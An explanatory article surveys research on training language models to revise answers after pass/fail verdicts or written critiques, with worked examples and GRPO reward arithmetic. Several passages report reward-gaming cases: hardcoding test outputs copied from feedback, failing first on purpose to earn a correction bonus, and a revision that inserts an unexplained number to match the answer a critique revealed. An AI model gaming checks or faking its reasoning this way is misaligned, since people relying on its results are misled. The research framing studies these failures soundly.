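# Pass/fail verdicts and written critiques as feedback for training language models to revise

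## How a model is trained to revise, and where feedback enters

A language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, drawing each token from probabilities that depend on the text so far. In reinforcement learning, the model answers questions, a program or another model scores the answers, and training adjusts the probabilities to make high-scoring answers more likely. The model usually gets one try at each question. Training a model to revise gives it a second try after it receives feedback on the first, and rewards the result. This skill matters because much of the work people give to models comes back to them, for example when a test fails or a user objects to an answer.

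The feedback may be a verdict, which only marks an answer right or wrong, or a critique, which describes in writing what is wrong and may also locate the error, explain it or propose a fix. A critique carries more information, so one would expect a model to learn more from it. Testing this requires care, because feedback can enter the training loop in two places and serves a different purpose in each.

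### One training episode

Suppose the question asks for a Python function that returns the median of a non-empty list of numbers. The policy, which is the usual name for the model in training, answers:

```python
def median(xs):
    return sorted(xs)[len(xs) // 2]
```

This works for lists of odd length. A list of even length has two middle values, and the median is their average, but the function returns the upper one. Given [1, 2, 3, 4] it returns 3, where the right answer is 2.5. A verifier, meaning a program that checks an answer against a known solution or a set of tests, runs the function and finds the failure. The policy could now receive either of these:

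- **Verdict:** "Incorrect."
- **Critique:** "Your function is right for lists of odd length. For lists of even length it returns the upper of the two middle values instead of their average, so [1, 2, 3, 4] gives 3. Handle even lengths separately."

The critic is the model or person that writes the critique. Raw output from a failed program falls between a pass/fail verdict and a written critique. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an error report that names a division by zero, the line where it happened and the last input. The report shows where the program failed, but the policy still has to work out why.

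Next, the training program builds a new prompt out of the question, the first answer and the feedback, and the policy writes a revision:

```python
def median(xs):
    s = sorted(xs)
    m = len(s) // 2
    if len(s) % 2 == 1:
        return s[m]
    return (s[m - 1] + s[m]) / 2
```

The verifier runs the tests again, they pass, and the revision receives a reward of 1. An optimization algorithm then adjusts the policy's weights, the numerical parameters that determine its token probabilities, so that answers like this one become more likely.

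Song, Chen and colleagues (2026) formalize the revision loop in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*. The policy receives a prompt x₀ and produces an answer y₀, and the critic returns feedback c₀. These three form a new prompt x₁, from which the policy produces the revision y₁. The reward for the revision, R(x₀, y₁), depends on the original prompt and the revision but not on the feedback. A mistaken critique can therefore lead the policy to a worse answer, but it does not change how that answer is scored.

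This loop involves two kinds of change. Between the first answer and the revision, the weights stay fixed, and the policy writes something different only because its prompt has changed. After the episode, training updates the weights, and the prompt, including the critique, is discarded. *Improving Interactive In-Context Learning from Natural Language Feedback* (Klissarov, Cook and colleagues, 2026) describes this as learning how to learn: the policy adapts to feedback within a conversation, and training across many conversations improves its ability to adapt.

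### Feedback as observation and feedback as reward

Feedback that goes into the prompt before the policy revises is an observation. The reward is a number that the optimization algorithm uses, and the policy need not receive it as text. The same check can supply both the observation and the reward, but it does not have to.

*RLEF* (Gehring, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) keeps the two separate in a loop for competitive programming. When a program fails any of a small set of public tests, the test output goes into the conversation and the policy tries again, up to three attempts in total. The reward comes at the end and also depends on a set of private tests. It is +1 if the final program passes every public and private test and −1 if it fails any, with a small penalty along the way for a response that contains no valid code. Using two sets saves time, because running every test after every attempt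 is slow. More importantly, if the reward depended only on the public tests, the policy could earn it by copying expected outputs from the feedback into its next program. In the median example, a program with a special case that returns 2.5 for exactly [1, 2, 3, 4] would pass the public test but fail a private test on [2, 4, 6, 8].

The verdict can also be left out of the prompt. In Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, correctness enters only through the reward. The second prompt contains a fixed instruction to the effect that the solution might contain an error and that the policy should correct it if so. The instruction is the same whether the answer is right or wrong, so the policy has to determine whether anything needs changing.

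Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A Simple "Try Again" Can Elicit Multi-Turn LLM Reasoning*, put a minimal verdict in the prompt, a phrase such as "Try Again" after a wrong answer, and end the episode when the answer is right. Ildiz, Gozeten and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Correct*, likewise append each failed attempt and its pass/fail mark to the prompt, and also use the marks to compute the reward.

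Klissarov and colleagues give the policy a written critique instead of a bare pass/fail mark. The critic is a language model whose prompt contains the reference solution or the test results, along with an instruction not to reveal the answer. The instruction is meant to prevent leakage, where the policy copies the answer from the critique instead of correcting its work. The reward is still a pass/fail verdict, 1 if the policy reaches a correct answer and 0 if it runs out of turns. *MulFeRL* (2026) also puts verbal feedback in the next prompt and uses a binary reward from a verifier.

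All of this requires a task whose answers a program can check. No program can check a short story, so for creative writing Song and colleagues take the reward from a judge, a language model that scores the answer. Critic and judge are separate roles even when one model fills both, because the critic's text goes to the policy and the judge's score goes to the optimizer.

| Combination | What the policy receives before revising | What sets the reward | Example |
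|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict as reward only | A fixed request to check the answer | Verifier | Kumar and colleagues |
| Verdict as observation and reward | A pass/fail mark or "Try Again" | Verifier | Liu and colleagues; Ildiz and colleagues |
| Critique as observation, verdict as reward | A written critique | Verifier | Klissarov and colleagues; Song and colleagues on puzzles and mathematics |
| Critique as observation, judge's opinion as reward | A written critique | A judge's score of the revision | Song and colleagues on creative writing |

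*Advancing LLM Reasoning with Natural Language and Numerical Feedback* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) offers two versions of its method. In one, a rule compares the answer with the known solution, sets the reward, and fills in a stock sentence stating that the solution is correct or incorrect. In the other, a model writes a step-by-step critique ending in "correct" or "incorrect", and that last word sets the reward. The second reward is therefore a model's opinion, though it has the form of a verdict. In *R2-Write* (2026), which covers open-ended writing, the policy reflects and revises within its own reasoning, and a judge compares the final text with a reference response. When a judge's opinion sets the reward, a revision that only looks better may receive as high a reward as one that is better.

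Most experiments described as comparing critiques with verdicts change only the model's input and keep a pass/fail reward. Song and colleagues, for instance, run a version of their training in which one sentence stating whether the previous answer was correct replaces the critique. If the critique produces better results in such an experiment, it helped the model write better revisions, which training then reinforced. This does not show that a critique would make a better reward, because the reward was pass/fail in both versions.

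The critiques in these experiments also tend to convey the verdict. Song and colleagues require their critic to end by stating whether the attempt was correct. In the loop used by Klissarov and colleagues, the critic intervenes only after a failure, so any critique signals that the answer was wrong. These experiments therefore measure the value of adding an explanation to a verdict. A pass/fail reward does not require the policy to use the explanation. As Song and colleagues point out, the training objective would still be well defined if meaningless tokens replaced the critique.

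### From rewards to weight changes

Many of these systems update the policy with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. GRPO samples several answers to the same question and scores each against the rest. The score is the advantage, and in its simplest form

advantage = reward − average reward of the group.

If the policy attempts the median exercise four times and only one revision passes the tests, the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, and their average is 0.25. The successful answer has an advantage of 1 − 0.25 = +0.75, and each failure has 0 − 0.25 = −0.25. Training raises the probability of the successful answer and lowers the probability of the others. If two of the four had passed, the advantages would be +0.5 and −0.5, so a success gets a larger advantage when it is rarer. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy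 Optimization* (Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu, 2026) shows that when k answers out of R are right, each right answer gets an advantage of 1 − k/R and each wrong one gets −k/R. The advantages always sum to zero, and if every answer earns the same reward, they are all zero and the group contributes nothing to training. Many implementations also divide by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, but Zhang and colleagues omit this step because they consider it a source of bias.

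Every token in an answer receives the same advantage. In the successful median function, the line that averages the two middle values gets +0.75, and so does the line that sorts the list, which was never at fault. The problem is worse when an episode includes a revision and one reward covers the whole episode, because the faulty first answer then receives the same advantage as the repair.

Ildiz and colleagues prove that naively rewarding each attempt separately distorts the objective when the goal is for the policy to succeed within a fixed number of attempts. Under that goal, a success on the first attempt is worth less if the second would probably have succeeded anyway. Their method therefore multiplies each attempt's advantage by the estimated probability that all later attempts would fail. If there are two attempts and the second succeeds half the time, the first gets a weight of 0.5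 and the second a weight of 1. Mishra and colleagues derive a related distortion in plain GRPO when rewards arrive at several turns. The algorithm compares the episode's total reward with an average for the opening prompt, so a later turn gets credit for reward that an earlier turn earned.

Liu et al. and Gehring et al. use an older algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which trains an additional network to predict the expected reward and uses that prediction instead of the group average. Reinforcement learning papers call this network a "critic" too, but it outputs a number, not a written critique.

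### First-attempt accuracy, corrections and regressions

A policy that scores well after revising may be good at revising, or it may simply have been right the first time. Kumar and colleagues separate the two by recording accuracy at both attempts along with two kinds of change. A correction turns a wrong answer right. A regression turns a right answer wrong. Counted as shares of all questions, they obey a simple identity:

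revised accuracy = first-attempt accuracy + corrections − regressions.

Policies can reach the same final score even if they differ in how readily they change their answers and how often those changes are wrong. One policy might get 60 of 100 questions right at first, then correct 10 answers and spoil 6, ending at 64. A second might also start at 60 and reach 64 by correcting 4 answers and spoiling none. A third, with no skill at revising, might get 64 right at first and copy out each answer unchanged.

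A model can revise a correct answer into a wrong one only if the loop continues after a correct answer. Cupiał, Pobłocki and colleagues (2026), in *What Drives Interactive Improvement from Feedback?*, end each conversation at the first correct answer, as do Liu and colleagues, so accuracy in their loops cannot fall with more attempts. To compare models with different starting points, Cupiał and colleagues divide the rise in accuracy by the share of questions the model initially got wrong. By this measure, a model that goes from 60% to 64% recovers a tenth of its failures, and one that goes from 80% to 84% recovers a fifth.

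Outside such a loop, the policy must learn when to keep its answer. Abbasloo and Cheng (2026), in *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back*, build this into the reward. Their policy answers a question, writes an argument against its own answer whether or not that answer is right, judges the argument, and answers again. They name two failures, capitulation and stubbornness. Capitulation is giving up a right answer under challenge, and stubbornness is ending on a wrong answer after the challenge offered the right one. Both carry the same penalty because penalizing only capitulation would favor a policy that never changes its answer.

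The reward design also determines how much the first answer counts. Kumar and colleagues add a bonus for progress between attempts, because a policy rewarded only for correctness can do well by perfecting its first answer and barely changing it afterwards. Liu and colleagues shrink the reward for a correct answer with each additional turn, which favors reaching one early. Song and colleagues prioritize the first answer, on the grounds that much of the feedback available in training, especially human criticism, will be missing when people use the model. They use revision in training to improve accuracy when the model sees only the original prompt.

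## What a pass/fail verdict teaches a revising model

A verdict has two possible outcomes, so it carries at most one bit of information, as much as a fair coin toss. It carries less when the outcome is predictable. For a policy that passes with probability p, the average information in a verdict is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits.

This equals 1 at p = 0.5 and about 0.29 at p = 0.05. The two terms are the contributions from passes and failures, as *bits per sample*, an essay on Dwarkesh Patel's website, points out. On a question the policy passes 5% of the time, a pass is surprising and gives 4.3 bits, but it happens only about once in twenty tries. Each failure gives 0.07 bits, because anyone who knew the policy's record would have expected it.

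Seeing the correct answer to the same question would provide 4.3 bits every time. In ordinary pre-training, a model learns to predict the next token of existing text, so it sees the correct answer at every token. According to *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, each token offers up to 16 bits early in pre-training and a few bits later. By contrast, a single verdict may cover an answer thousands of tokens long.

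Counting bits can mislead, though, because some bits help more than others. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), an essay its author calls speculative, notes that reinforcement learning often produces strong gains in as few as ten training steps. It suggests this happens because most of what a model learns from predicting text has little to do with succeeding at a given task, while everything in a verdict concerns success. On this account, a few bits are enough when the model is already close to doing the task, but far too few when it almost never succeeds.

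### Groups with nothing to compare

GRPO wastes some of the little information that verdicts carry, because it learns nothing from a group whose answers all earn the same reward. If the N answers in a group are independent and each passes with probability p, they all pass with probability p^N and all fail with probability (1 − p)^N. The chance of identical rewards is therefore

p^N + (1 − p)^N.

For p = 0.05 and N = 8, the probability that all verdicts in a group agree is about 0.66, almost all of it from groups in which every attempt fails. Eight failures together carry about 0.6 bits of information, but GRPO gives each an advantage of zero. PPO does not use a group average, so it would still give each failure a slightly negative advantage.

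Ellison, Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *Where Groups Split*, prove the formula and tabulate it for several group sizes:

| Pass rate | 4 answers | 8 answers | 16 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 81% | 66% | 44% |
| 10% | 66% | 43% | 19% |
| 25% | 32% | 10% | 1% |
| 50% | 13% | 0.8% | under 0.1% |

The values for 95%, 90% and 75% mirror those for 5%, 10% and 25%, so questions the policy almost always passes provide as little training signal as those it almost always fails. The formula also has to be applied to each question separately. If the policy passes half the questions 5% of the time and the other half 95% of the time, its average pass rate is 50%, but two in three groups still contain only identical rewards.

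Real training runs waste groups on this scale. When Ellison and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, on about 17,000 mathematics problems in groups of eight, only 45.8% of the groups contained both passes and failures. One remedy, dynamic sampling, discards a group with identical rewards and samples the question again. It generated 48% more groups per update in their runs, but raised average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks only from 37.7% to 38.5%. Choosing the questions in advance worked better. Ellison and colleagues first trained briefly on 512 questions, measured the pass rate on every question before and after, and favored questions whose pass rate had risen away from zero without nearing 100%. The share of mixed groups rose to 60.7% and accuracy to 39.5%.

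Mixed groups also contribute different amounts to the update. In the version of GRPO that divides by the standard deviation, the update pushes the policy away from the average wrong answer and toward the average right one. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) shows that the strength of this push equals the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which is √(k(N − k))/N when k of the N answers pass. With eight answers, the strength is 0.33 when one passes and 0.5 when four pass.

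Across many training checkpoints, *Train Less, Learn More* (2026) found a strong negative correlation (r = −0.86) between performance and the share of questions on which every answer failed. This doesn't establish how much the wasted groups harm the final model, since a weaker model will fail more questions completely whatever the cause of its weakness. A group with identical rewards can also still change the weights. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026) points out that GRPO usually includes a penalty for drifting away from a reference model, which still changes the weights when all the advantages are zero but teaches the policy nothing about the question.

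This arithmetic shows one way a critique can help even when the reward stays pass/fail. Suppose the policy's revisions of a failed answer succeed 5% of the time after a bare "Incorrect" and 25% of the time after a useful critique. In groups of eight revisions, the share in which every revision gets the same reward would fall from 66% to 10%, so most groups would include both passes and failures.

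### What "wrong" is worth before the next try

A verdict in the prompt can also help the policy directly, by ruling out an answer. Suppose the policy has three candidate answers to a question: A, which is wrong and has probability 0.5; B, which is right and has probability 0.3; and C, which is wrong and has probability 0.2. If its first answer fails, the policy's chance of being right on the second try depends on how it chooses the next answer.

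| Second try | Chance of success within two tries | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats the first answer | 30% | 0.3 |
| Samples again, ignoring the verdict | 51% | 1 − 0.7² |
| Rules out the rejected answer | 67.5% | 0.3 + 0.5 × (0.3/0.5) + 0.2 × (0.3/0.8) |

Sampling again without the verdict adds 21 percentage points, and using the verdict adds another 16.5. Rejecting A doubles B's probability from 0.3 to 0.6, whereas rejecting C raises it only to 0.375. A verdict is thus most useful when the policy assigns a high probability to one wrong answer.

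Ruling out a wrong answer helps much less when errors are spread over many answers. If B kept its probability of 0.3 but seventy wrong answers shared the rest equally, ruling out one of them would raise the chance of success within two tries from 51% to 51.2%. Programs and proofs are closer to this case than multiple-choice questions are. In the median exercise, "Incorrect" rules out the one function the policy wrote, but many other functions mishandle lists of even length in the same way, and only an explanation of the fault could rule them all out.

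Liu and colleagues, who trained models with "Try Again" as feedback, formalize the advantage of ruling out rejected answers. They prove that the best policy that conditions on earlier attempts does at least as well as the best policy that samples every attempt independently, because a policy that sees earlier attempts can always ignore them. The proof covers only the best possible policies. A policy that keeps repeating a rejected answer does worse than one that samples independently, and ordinary training pushes models toward such repetition.

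### Training with "try again"

Liu and colleagues first tested a model they had trained to answer each question once. They gave it up to five turns per problem, with a short message after each wrong answer. In about 70% of the cases where it failed, it gave the same wrong answer all five times. Published models from other groups had a milder form of the problem. The share of their answers that were new fell after single-answer training with each of four algorithms. For instance, it fell from 78.0% to 65.7% in a model with 32 billion parameters and from 38.0% to 15.4% in one with 1.5 billion.

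They attribute the repetition to single-answer training, which concentrates probability on few answers. The chance that two independent samples agree is the sum of the squared probabilities of the answers. For probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, that chance is 0.38, but if training sharpens them to 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05, it rises to about 0.82. The calculation applies only if the policy ignores the feedback, so it accounts for the repetition only if single-answer training has also left the policy unresponsive to being told it is wrong.

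To change this, they trained over several turns. The main experiment used Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a model with three billion parameters, and competition-style problems from the MATH portion of a dataset called MetaMathQA. Training ran for 200 PPO steps, with sixteen episodes for each of eight problems per step. Two additions to the reward shaped how the policy used its turns:

- **Reward decay.** The reward for a right answer halves with each additional turn, so a success on the third turn earns 0.25.
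- **Repetition penalty.** The episode loses λ(1 − E/T), where T is the number of turns, E the number of different answers and λ a chosen weight. Five different answers cost nothing, and the same answer five times costs 0.8λ.

Both had the intended effect. Halving the reward cut the average number of turns by roughly 10% compared with other reward schedules, with a similar success rate. The share of non-repeated answers rose from 79.7% to 92.8% during training, according to the project's web page, *UFO*.

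The trained policy solved up to 14% more problems within five turns than a single-answer model did. The single-answer model got five independent samples and succeeded if any was right, which corresponds to the 51% row in the three-answer example. Extra tries alone therefore cannot explain the gain. When both kinds of model ran in the same five-turn loop, the advantage of multi-turn training was smaller, a little over 6% in relative terms. Training with ten turns brought no gain over training with five. Multi-turn training did not reduce single-turn accuracy.

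Four other models, with between one and seven billion parameters, also improved on the mathematics problems. Gains on other subjects were common but uneven. On MMLU, a general-knowledge test, the main model's five-turn success rate was 75.2% before training, 66.8% after single-answer training on mathematics, and 85.2% after training with "try again". MMLU questions have four options, so a model that never repeated a rejected answer would reach 100% in five turns. The model trained with "try again" evidently still repeated some. On HotpotQA, whose questions draw on several Wikipedia passages, one of the Llama models did worse after multi-turn training than after single-answer training.

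To test how much of this came from the words "try again", Liu and colleagues repeated the five-turn training with a blank in place of the message. The version with the message did over 8% better at its peak. Because the episode ends on success, a policy could in principle learn that a blank turn means its last answer was wrong, but saying so explicitly still helped. The exact phrase mattered little, with "Incorrect" and "Incorrect. Please think again" giving similar results. It is unclear whether the message helps when the policy receives it only in training, because the paper reports an improvement and the project page reports none.

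The experiment did not test whether a richer message would have worked better. An appendix includes a prompt telling a tutor model to write a hint of one or two sentences without revealing the answer, but the paper reports no results for it. The experiment therefore shows that a policy can learn to use a verdict, but not how much an explanation would add.

It also shows a limit of rewarding only the final answer. In one printed example, the policy has to find an unknown entry of a matrix. Its third-turn solution gives the right value but still miscalculates the matrix's inverse, and it receives 0.25, the full reward for a third-turn success. A solution that reached the same answer through sound reasoning would have received the same verdict.

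### Training with a varying number of attempts

*Learning from Failures in Multi-Attempt Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reaches a similar result with a simpler reward. The policy, a version of Qwen 2.5 Math with 1.5 billion parameters, trained on 8,000 mathematics questions. For each question, the program randomly set a limit of one to five attempts and prompted the policy again after each wrong answer until it answered correctly or reached the limit. A right answer earned +1 on any attempt, a wrong answer in the correct format −0.5, and anything else −1. Repetition carried no extra penalty. Varying the limit was meant to teach the policy to answer carefully when it had one attempt and to explore when it had more.

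A second attempt raised the multi-attempt policy's average accuracy from 45.6% to 52.5%, while a model trained on single answers rose only from 42.3% to 43.2%. The multi-attempt policy recovered about 13% of the questions it had first got wrong, and the single-answer model under 2%. The multi-attempt policy was also three points more accurate on the first try, so practice at recovering from failures did not make its initial answers worse.

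The single-answer model's tiny gain and the repetition that Liu and colleagues observed suggest that a model that can solve problems does not necessarily know how to use a verdict. Both experiments used small models and mostly math problems, whose final answers are short and easy to rule out.

### A verdict as a stop signal

Both of these loops stop at the first right answer, so the verdict also keeps the policy from changing a right answer to a wrong one. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) showed in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* how much of the apparent success of early self-correction methods depended on stopping this way.

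The models answered a question, reviewed the answer for problems and answered again, for up to two rounds, using only prompts and no training. In one condition, the program compared each answer with the solution and stopped as soon as an answer was correct. In the other, the models received no outside feedback and had to decide whether to keep their answers. The tests were GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge.

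| Model and test | First answer | Two rounds, stopping when right | Two rounds, no verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9% | 84.3% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8% | 89.7% | 41.8% |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5% | 97.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0% | 85.5% | 80.0% |

Without the stop signal, revision lowered accuracy in every case where it had raised it before. In the worst case, GPT-3.5's accuracy on CommonSenseQA fell to 38.1% after one round. That drop means the model changed right answers to wrong ones on at least 37.7% of all questions. Huang and colleagues suggest that the wrong options on this test look plausible, so asking the model to find problems pushes it toward another option. On GSM8K, GPT-3.5 kept its answer about three-quarters of the time, but when it changed one, it more often went from right to wrong than from wrong to right. Other wordings of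 the review prompt did not improve accuracy.

They concluded that these models could not judge whether their own reasoning was correct, and that earlier studies had supplied that judgment from outside. They also objected that anyone who already has the solution doesn't need the model's answer. This objection holds for exam questions but is weaker for programming, where someone can write tests without knowing the program that will pass them.

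### Training a policy to revise with no verdict

If no verifier is available when people use a model, the model has to learn both when to revise and how. Kumar and colleagues trained a model in this setting, with no verdict between attempts, using a method they called SCoRe.

The researchers first trained Gemini 1.5 Flash to imitate examples in which a wrong first answer was followed by a right second one. The trained models mostly made small edits or none. In one variant, which also included examples of right answers left unchanged, the model never turned a right answer wrong or a wrong one right. Part of the trouble was that the examples contained mistakes the model had made before this training, and the training changed which mistakes it made. As training went on, the model got better at correcting the old mistakes but worse at correcting its current ones.

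Ordinary reinforcement learning on the second answer solved that problem, because the policy now trained on its own mistakes. Both answers improved, but the gap between them did not grow, because the policy learned to improve its first answer and then repeat it. On the training questions, this can score as well as learning to revise.

SCoRe counters this in two stages. In the first, only the second answer earns a reward, and a strong penalty keeps the first answer close to what the original model would have written. The policy cannot improve its score by improving its first answer, so it has to learn to revise. In the second stage both answers earn a reward of 1 if right and 0 if wrong, and the second also receives the bonus

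α × (r₂ − r₁),

where r₁ and r₂ are the two rewards and α is a constant, ideally above 1. A correction therefore adds α and a regression subtracts it. Taken literally, this invites abuse: with α above 1, failing first and then succeeding earns 1 + α in total, more than the 2 for being right twice. The policy did not learn to fail on purpose, however, since its first-attempt accuracy went up.

| Gemini 1.5 Flash on MATH | First answer | Corrections | Regressions | Second answer |
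|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 52.6% | 4.6% | 15.8% | 41.4% |
| After SCoRe | 60.0% | 5.8% | 1.4% | 64.4% |

The second answer improved by 23 points. About 7 of these came from better first answers, about 14 from fewer regressions, and only 1.2 from extra corrections. The policy mainly learned to leave right answers alone. A stop signal would have protected them without any training. If the original model had been stopped whenever its first answer was right, it would have finished at 52.6% + 4.6% = 57.2%. On the HumanEval programming benchmark, SCoRe training helped more by increasing corrections, which rose from 7.9% to 15.2% of all problems, while regressions fell only from 4.9% to 3.0%.

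Both stages contributed to the gain from first to second answer on MATH, which was 4.4 points with the full method, 2.2 without the first stage and 2.6 without the bonus. A model trained on single answers lost 2.4 points when asked to revise.

Later work again gave the model the verdict between attempts, and *Learning from Failures in Multi-Attempt Reinforcement Learning* explains why this makes training easier. The model makes a second attempt only after a failure, so it gets no reward for repeating its first answer, the strategy that ordinary reinforcement learning got stuck on. The multi-attempt policy learned to revise in a single stage of standard training.

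Research on revision without a verdict also came to include revision within a single answer. The same paper points to DeepSeek R1 Zero, a model that began to check and correct its own work while reasoning, without any training on second attempts. Huang and colleagues tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2, which predate such models, so their findings do not show that newer models are equally unable to find their own mistakes. But checking an answer before giving it is a different skill from abandoning it after it has been rejected. Like R1 Zero, the models that repeated a wrong answer five times had learned from verdicts on their final answers, but they had never had to respond to one.

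## Training with a written critique in the prompt

A verdict leaves the policy to work out why its answer failed. A critic can do part of that work, and how much depends on what it writes. For the faulty median function, a critique could contain any of the following:

| Content | In the median exercise |
|---|---|
| Place of the error | The `return` line |
| Kind of error | Wrong results for one class of input, lists of even length |
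| Cause | Such a list has two middle values, and the index picks the upper one |
| Proposed repair | Average the two middle values when the length is even |
| The answer itself | The corrected function |

A critic can get some of these right and others wrong. Zhang and colleagues print a critique that OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote about an answer to a geometry question. A sphere fits exactly inside a cone, the sphere's surface has the same area as the cone's base, and the policy has to find the cosine of the angle at the cone's tip. The policy used the cone's height in an equation that needed its slant height, and answered 0. The critic correctly located the error in that equation but wrongly said that the equation overlooked the equal areas. It proposed a repair that would have worked, using a formula for the radius of a circle inscribed in a triangle, and then gave the correct answer, 7/25.

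### Why locating an error shortens the search

In *Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees*, Xu, Nie and colleagues (2025) explain mathematically how such details can speed up learning. In their model, an agent repeatedly chooses an action and receives feedback in words. Each action also earns a reward that the agent never sees. The agent considers hypotheses, each a complete description of the problem that implies a reward for every action, and discards those that conflict with the feedback. They prove that, under suitable assumptions, learning this way is no harder than learning from rewards and is exponentially easier in some problems.

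One of their examples is a reasoning problem with a single hidden solution of L steps and S options for each step. Their measure of difficulty, the transfer eluder dimension, is roughly the number of attempts that can each still teach the agent something new about the reward. It depends heavily on the feedback:

| Feedback on a failed attempt | Difficulty grows as | For S = 10 and L = 6 |
|---|---|---|
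| Verdict only | S^L | 1,000,000 |
| Position of the first wrong step | S × L | 60 |
| Correction of the first wrong step | L | 6 |

A combination lock with six dials of ten digits has the same structure. If the lock only opens or stays shut, a failed attempt rules out one combination in a million. If a critic also reports that the third dial is the first wrong one, the first two digits must be right and the third must change, which leaves 9 × 10 × 10 × 10 = 9,000 combinations. The agent can turn the third dial until the critic points to a later one. If it works through all six dials this way, it will fail at most 54 times, because each dial has nine wrong digits. If the critic also supplies the right digit, six critiques are enough.

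On average, the verdict on a random first guess carries about 0.00002 bits of information, while the position of the first wrong dial carries about half a bit.

Zhang and colleagues use this argument to justify training with critiques. But a language model doesn't guess at random, and the advantage of critiques over verdicts shrinks quickly as the policy improves. Suppose the policy gets each of six steps right 80% of the time. With verdicts alone, it needs 1/0.8⁶, or about 3.8, attempts on average. If a critic locates the first error each time and the policy resamples only from that step onward, it needs 2.5. At 30% per step, it needs 1,372 attempts with verdicts alone and 15 with the critic. The argument therefore applies mainly to questions the policy almost never gets right, where verdicts also give GRPO no training signal.

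It also assumes that the critic is right. In the formal version, the feedback must, on average, fit the true hypothesis at least as well as any other. Xu and colleagues show that learning can tolerate small departures from this, but feedback made of random text makes the difficulty infinite. On the lock, a critic that wrongly blames the second dial makes the agent abandon a correct digit, and if the agent never retries rejected digits, it will never open the lock. If each critique is right 90% of the time, the chance that all are right is 53% for six critiques but only 0.3% for 54. A critic that supplies corrections needs to give fewer critiques, so it has fewer chances to mislead the agent.

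The calculation also requires errors to be separable, as they are in a lock with one combination, where each digit is right or wrong regardless of the others. Most mathematics problems have several valid solutions, and a step can be true without helping to solve the problem. The calculation allows a new critique after every failure, but in the training that Zhang and colleagues describe, each failed answer gets one critique and one revision, so the critic has to deal with all the errors at once.

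Finally, the policy has to use the critique. Zhang and colleagues report that it sometimes does not, which they attribute to a lack of training in revision. In their example, the policy had to maximize an expression in three variables. It made a valid substitution using tangents, then assumed without justification that two angles were equal, and got 105/32. GPT-4o's critique objected to the valid substitution and did not mention the assumption. The critique did state the correct maximum, 10/3, but the policy did not use it, and its revision was wrong again. Following the rest of the critique would not have helped.

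### Critique-GRPO step by step

Zhang and colleagues call their method Critique-GRPO. In its main version, training on a question goes as follows:

1. The policy writes seven answers. GPT-4o, whose prompt includes the reference answer, writes a step-by-step critique of each one, ending in a verdict. If this verdict disagrees with a rule-based check of the final answer, GPT-4o writes a new critique.
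2. If all seven answers are wrong, the policy revises each of them, under an instruction to address every issue in the critique.
3. The training program adds one revision to the seven original answers. It chooses a correct revision if there is one and a random revision otherwise.
4. GRPO compares the eight answers and updates the policy.

Seven wrong answers to a question have an average reward of 0 and contribute nothing to the update. If the program adds a correct revision, the average rises to 1/8, so the revision has an advantage of +0.875 and each wrong answer has an advantage of −0.125.

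The check in the first step makes the critic's verdict reliable, but not its diagnosis. A critique that places the error in the wrong step still passes if it ends with the correct verdict.

The update treats the revision as if the policy had written it in reply to the question alone, without the critique. The method is meant to improve first answers, so its test scores measure a single attempt without feedback.

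Because the policy would seldom have written such a revision unaided, some of its tokens have a low probability under the original prompt. The method therefore includes policy shaping, which changes how strongly each token in the revision affects the update. For a token with probability π, the weight is

0.1π / (π + 0.1)².

This peaks at 0.25 when π = 0.1 and falls to 0.09 when π = 0.9, so training concentrates on tokens to which the policy gave a low but not negligible probability. The method also drops the usual penalty for drifting from a reference model. Including a larger share of revisions in each group destabilized training, and a ratio of seven original answers to one revision worked best.

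### Three kinds of feedback on the same failures

Before training with critiques, Zhang and colleagues tested whether critiques could help where ordinary reinforcement learning had stopped working. They took models that had already trained with GRPO on 4,000 mathematics questions and sampled four answers to each question from each model. They kept the questions on which all four answers were wrong and asked the models to revise each answer after one of three kinds of feedback: a statement that the solution was incorrect, the same statement with the correct final answer, or a critique by GPT-4o. They counted a question as rescued if at least one of its four revisions was correct.

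| Model | Questions failed four times | Rescued by "incorrect" | Rescued by "incorrect" plus the answer | Rescued by a critique |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Base | 29.07% | 7.05% | 6.88% | 55.37% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 17.18% | 11.21% | 12.23% | 66.96% |
| Qwen3-8B, a reasoning model | 3.75% | 8.67% | 10.67% | 20.00% |

Critiques worked much better than the bare verdict for all three models, even though GPT-4o produced a usable critique for only 50% to 66% of the failed answers. The reasoning model's result is less certain because it failed only 150 questions (3.75%). It corrected 30 of these after a critique and 13 after the bare verdict. The experiment had no retry control, in which the policy tries again without any informative text, so some of the corrections after "incorrect" may be lucky second tries.

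A revision counts as successful if its final answer passes the rule-based check, regardless of its reasoning. The paper's own example of a success, in the appendix, is the revision of the cone problem. It introduces the formula that the critic recommended, but still derives that the tangent of half the angle at the tip is 1. In the last line, it uses 3/4 instead of 1, without explanation, and gets 7/25. The value 3/4 is correct but contradicts the revision's own reasoning. The critique had stated the answer, and the policy appears to have chosen a number that would produce it.

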